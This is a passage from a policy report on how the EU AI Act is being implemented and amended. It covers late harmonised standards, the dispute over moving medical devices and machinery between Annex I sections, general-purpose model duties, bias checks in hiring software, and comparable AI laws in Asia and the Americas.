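European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed its April 2025 deadline. RAPS reported a conference speaker as saying that more than a dozen were in preparation, on subjects such as data governance and human oversight.

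The standards may fall short even when they are finished. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that they will cover only part of the Act's requirements, and that the Commission has signalled that many will not give companies the presumption of compliance. The association wanted the law changed, so it had a reason to stress these gaps, but the Commission's own request for a delay is consistent with its account.

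Testing capacity is the other shortage. Notified bodies, which do the testing, need a designation under the Act before they can fully take on this work. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intend to apply, according to figures from their association, Team-NB, cited by DIGITALEUROPE. Team-NB expects that designation may not be able to start until early 2027. That would leave well under two years for authorities to designate notified bodies and for those bodies to assess every high-risk device.

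The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start only once standards were available. The certification company BSI (2026) objected that standards are voluntary and often late, so nobody could plan around such a date, and asked for fixed deadlines. The EU chose fixed deadlines, which will apply even if the standards are not ready. EU device law is a discouraging precedent, since legislators have extended its transition periods several times.

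Aviation's committee also missed its deadlines, but manufacturers had no duty to meet in the meantime, because authorities accept a standard only once it is finished. The EU set the duty first and commissioned the technical standards afterwards. According to Orrick, the Omnibus adds to the backlog by requiring the Commission to request standards that cover the Act and the older product laws together. A device maker would then have one set to follow.

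### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the Act has two sections, which list the EU laws on products that can contain high-risk AI. In 2024, Section A held twelve laws, covering machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods. Section B holds laws on vehicles, trains, marine equipment and aircraft.

Both the Act and the sector law apply to a Section A product, such as the chest-scan software. The Act's high-risk duties apply only if the sector law requires an outside check, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains.

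The EU's version of IMDRF's risk grid, an old harmonisation text, puts even the lowest category in a class that needs an outside certificate. Because of that requirement, the acne program is high-risk AI in Germany, although it needs no such certificate in Australia.

Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to Section B products. The high-risk requirements apply to manufacturers when the EU writes them into the sector's own law, as Article 108 requires for aviation.

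### Why machinery moved and medical devices stayed

The Commission's Omnibus proposal did not change the two lists. On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted to move every Section A law into Section B. In their revised position of 17 April, the member states wanted medical devices to stay under both sets of rules (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The final deal moved only machinery into Section B.

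MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes machinery's success to sustained pressure from Germany. Machinery also had a better legal case than most sectors. TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing group, found that eleven of the twelve Section A laws had no requirements specific to AI. The exception is presumably the 2023 Machinery Regulation, which requires an outside check of safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour.

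For example, a robot arm may have a camera that stops it when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, its maker would have had to comply with both the Act and machinery law from August 2027. Now the maker has to comply only with machinery law, and the Commission can add AI requirements to that law through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that does not need a full new law. If the Commission is late, the robot will go on sale under machinery rules that lack most of the Act's requirements on data and human oversight.

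The laws left in Section A got a smaller concession. The Commission may limit the Act's application where one of these laws already has AI requirements equivalent to the Act's. If TÜV AI.Lab's count is right, few of them currently do.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that tunes the robot's speed to save electricity would probably be excluded, while the camera would still count.

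### The dispute over medical devices

On 16 December 2025, less than a month after proposing the Omnibus, the Commission proposed a revision of EU medical device law. Article 4 of the proposal would move the two device laws from Section A to Section B after all. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026), this would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Notified bodies would need AI expertise and would check the AI as part of the ordinary device assessment.

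Device makers want this because they think the Act adds a second layer to rules that already work. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, and the association thinks a separate AI procedure would add no useful check.

The claim that manufacturers face a separate procedure is weak. DIGITALEUROPE says in one answer that a manufacturer faces two assessments that cannot be merged, but its later answer describes Article 43(3) of the Act, under which the device assessment includes the AI requirements. Team-NB, whose members carry out the assessments, says that there is a single integrated procedure and that developers would face the same requirements in either section.

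Two complaints still hold. The first is that the Act and device law overlap without quite matching. DIGITALEUROPE points out that "risk" means different things in the two laws. An update to the chest-scan software might also count as a major change under one law but not the other. The second is that notified bodies are in short supply, and a manufacturer that can't find one designated for both laws may need two.

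DIGITALEUROPE also argues that missing AI standards would force companies that normally certify their own products to pay an outside tester, since they can self-certify only by following harmonised standards. This may matter for toys or radio equipment, but it hardly matters for medical devices, which count as high-risk AI only if they need an outside tester anyway. The same point weakens the association's suggestion that testing companies defend Section A to win business, at least for medical devices.

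Doctors' and patients' groups worry most about hospitals. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a brief by three academics, argues that many errors arise when clinicians use a device, whereas device law mainly regulates manufacturers. Under the Act, a hospital that uses the chest-scan software must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. DIGITALEUROPE says all high-risk obligations would still apply after a move to Section B. But CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter from European doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumer groups, says device law has no basis for duties on users or for the Act's protection of fundamental rights. The doctors have the better argument on hospitals, unless legislators add such duties to device law.

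The groups also disagree about how long a move would leave devices without AI rules. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the TIC Council, which represents testing companies, has warned of a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE itself expects a negligible gap, because the high-risk duties are delayed anyway and delegated acts are quick. Aviation has been in Section B from the start and its regulator had done years of preparatory work, yet aircraft makers still had no binding AI requirements more than two years after the Act entered into force. A gap of a few years looks more likely than either estimate.

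DIGITALEUROPE also cites a safeguard from Parliament's March position, under which the sector rules could not go beyond the Act's requirements. That would stop the Commission from writing stricter rules for devices, but not weaker ones.

The German Medical Association (2026) said in July that it would prefer to leave devices in Section A. If they are moved, it wants legislators to copy the Act's high-risk requirements and its duties on users into device law. Hospitals would then keep their duties and nobody would have to wait for delegated acts, but Parliament and the Council would have to renegotiate the wording of those requirements.

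### Where the device revision stands

In June 2026 several member states supported moving devices, though some wanted to give the Commission more powers to set AI requirements for them, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The Council adopted its common position on 8 December. That day the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the position lowered safety requirements for AI. This suggests that governments have now accepted at least part of what they refused in the Omnibus.

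Parliament's public health committee has approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. It probably voted in early December, since Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that a vote was due in December. The internal market committee had opposed the proposed move to Section B in a draft opinion. Parliament aimed to settle its position in early 2027, before negotiating with the Council.

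If the negotiators' revision takes effect after August 2028, the chest-scan company will have to comply with the Act directly and then switch to a new set of rules.

The Commission's proposal also has a section on international co-operation, which encourages regulators to converge and rely on one another's work. Most member states support the aim but want to protect the Council's powers over international agreements. These provisions could matter more to a company selling in four countries than the choice between Sections A and B, because they might help German and Brazilian authorities use the same evidence.

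### General-purpose models and hiring software

The EU did not postpone the Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Since August 2025 these makers have had to document each new model, publish a summary of its training data, have a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on the model. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but legislators added one during the negotiations, as chatbots based on these models spread. The chapter's binding duties began nine months before IOSCO published its toolkit.

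Sector regulators have no comparable power over model makers. If the chest-scan company adds a supplier's language model to draft the radiologist's report, a device regulator can question the company but usually has no authority over the supplier. Under the AI Act, the supplier must tell the company what the model can and can't do. That helps, but a summary of the training data is too general to prove that the model wasn't trained on the company's test scans.

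Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office is the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect that company on site. AKOS lists exceptions for regulated products, financial institutions, courts and police, so device and bank supervisors continue to oversee their own firms.

The Act also covers uses that no harmonisation body handles, such as recruitment software. Countries have discrimination and data protection laws, but recruitment inspectors have no international forum for agreeing on how to test a program that ranks job applicants. From December 2027 the vendor of such a program must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must tell candidates that it uses the program. The vendor usually checks its own compliance, so enforcement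 will depend on national authorities that many member states were slow to set up.

One Omnibus change makes the bias check more practical by allowing developers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the program, and it shortlists 255 of 850 applicants from the ethnic majority (30%) and 27 of 150 from a minority (18%). A vendor without data on ethnicity sees only that 282 of the 1,000 were shortlisted. Before using sensitive data, the vendor must consider whether other data, such as synthetic data, would do. But it has no duty to process sensitive data, and a vendor that would rather not know about such a gap can probably rely on other methods.

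### Does the Act set global norms?

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. The EU has strict rules, officials able to enforce them, and a large market that companies can't easily leave. If making a separate version for Europe costs more than meeting EU rules everywhere, a company applies them worldwide. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. In the de jure effect, other governments pass similar laws, often because companies that already comply want their rivals at home to face the same costs.

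Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and expected both effects for parts of the Act. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted a more limited effect that year, arguing that international standards would shape AI in regulated products alongside the Act and that companies could adapt much other software to each market. Marco Almada and Anca Radu later argued that, because the Act takes the form of product safety law, other countries that copy it may import its paperwork without the protection of rights that the EU says it wants to export.

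Medical software gives more support to the sceptics. The chest-scan company may already have to run different versions in American, Japanese and German hospitals because each country handles updates differently. It could then limit its EU features and records to the German version. It might still reuse its European documentation elsewhere, but only if a regulator there asks for something similar.

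General-purpose models fit Bradford's theory better, because a company trains one expensive model and sells it everywhere. Much of what the Act requires, such as a copyright policy, affects training itself, and a separate European model would be costly. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, while Meta refused. Some large firms would therefore rather comply than leave the market, but they may not give users elsewhere the same protection.

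The postponement weakens both effects for high-risk systems. Companies can't apply unfinished standards worldwide, and governments that want to copy the Act have no enforcement record to learn from.

### Horizontal laws in Asia and the Americas

Several countries have passed horizontal AI laws since the EU did, and some of these laws took effect before the EU's high-risk duties.

| Country | Passed | In force | In common with the EU Act | Main differences |
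|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | December 2024 | January 2026 | List of sensitive uses, labels on AI-generated content, extra duties for very large models | No list of banned practices; low fines, deferred for at least a year |
| Japan | May 2025 | September 2025, in full | Covers all sectors | No risk categories and no fines |
| Vietnam | December 2025 | March 2026 | Risk tiers and checks on high-risk systems | More time for existing systems, above all in health, education and finance |

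South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest of the three to the EU model. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and transport. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country, much as the EU Act requires of makers from outside the EU. Extra safety duties start at 10²⁶ calculations used in training, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

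These similarities probably reflect some borrowing, since Korean legislators could follow the EU negotiations and passed their law seven months after the EU adopted its own. But they had been debating AI bills for several years, and two parliaments could arrive at a list of sensitive uses independently. Korea's enforcement is also much milder, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while breaches of the EU's high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Japan chose to promote AI and leave binding rules mostly to existing laws, so its act is a poor example of the Brussels effect.

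Delays are common outside the EU too. Colorado passed an act on high-risk AI in May 2024, and its legislature first postponed its start from February to June 2026. Critics of the EU Act can read these delays as a sign that general AI laws set requirements nobody yet knows how to check. Supporters can answer that legislators are giving firms time to prepare, as OSFI and Singapore did when they set starting dates for their guidelines.

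Canada's sector regulators issued guidance covering AI even though its horizontal AI bill failed. The government introduced the bill, which had a category of "high-impact" systems, in June 2022, and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Health Canada issued its guidance on machine learning devices the next month, and OSFI finished its model risk guideline that September. Canadian recruiters still have no national AI law to follow, but banks will have to meet OSFI's expectations for their AI models from May 2027, seven months before the EU's high-risk duties first apply to makers of hiring software.
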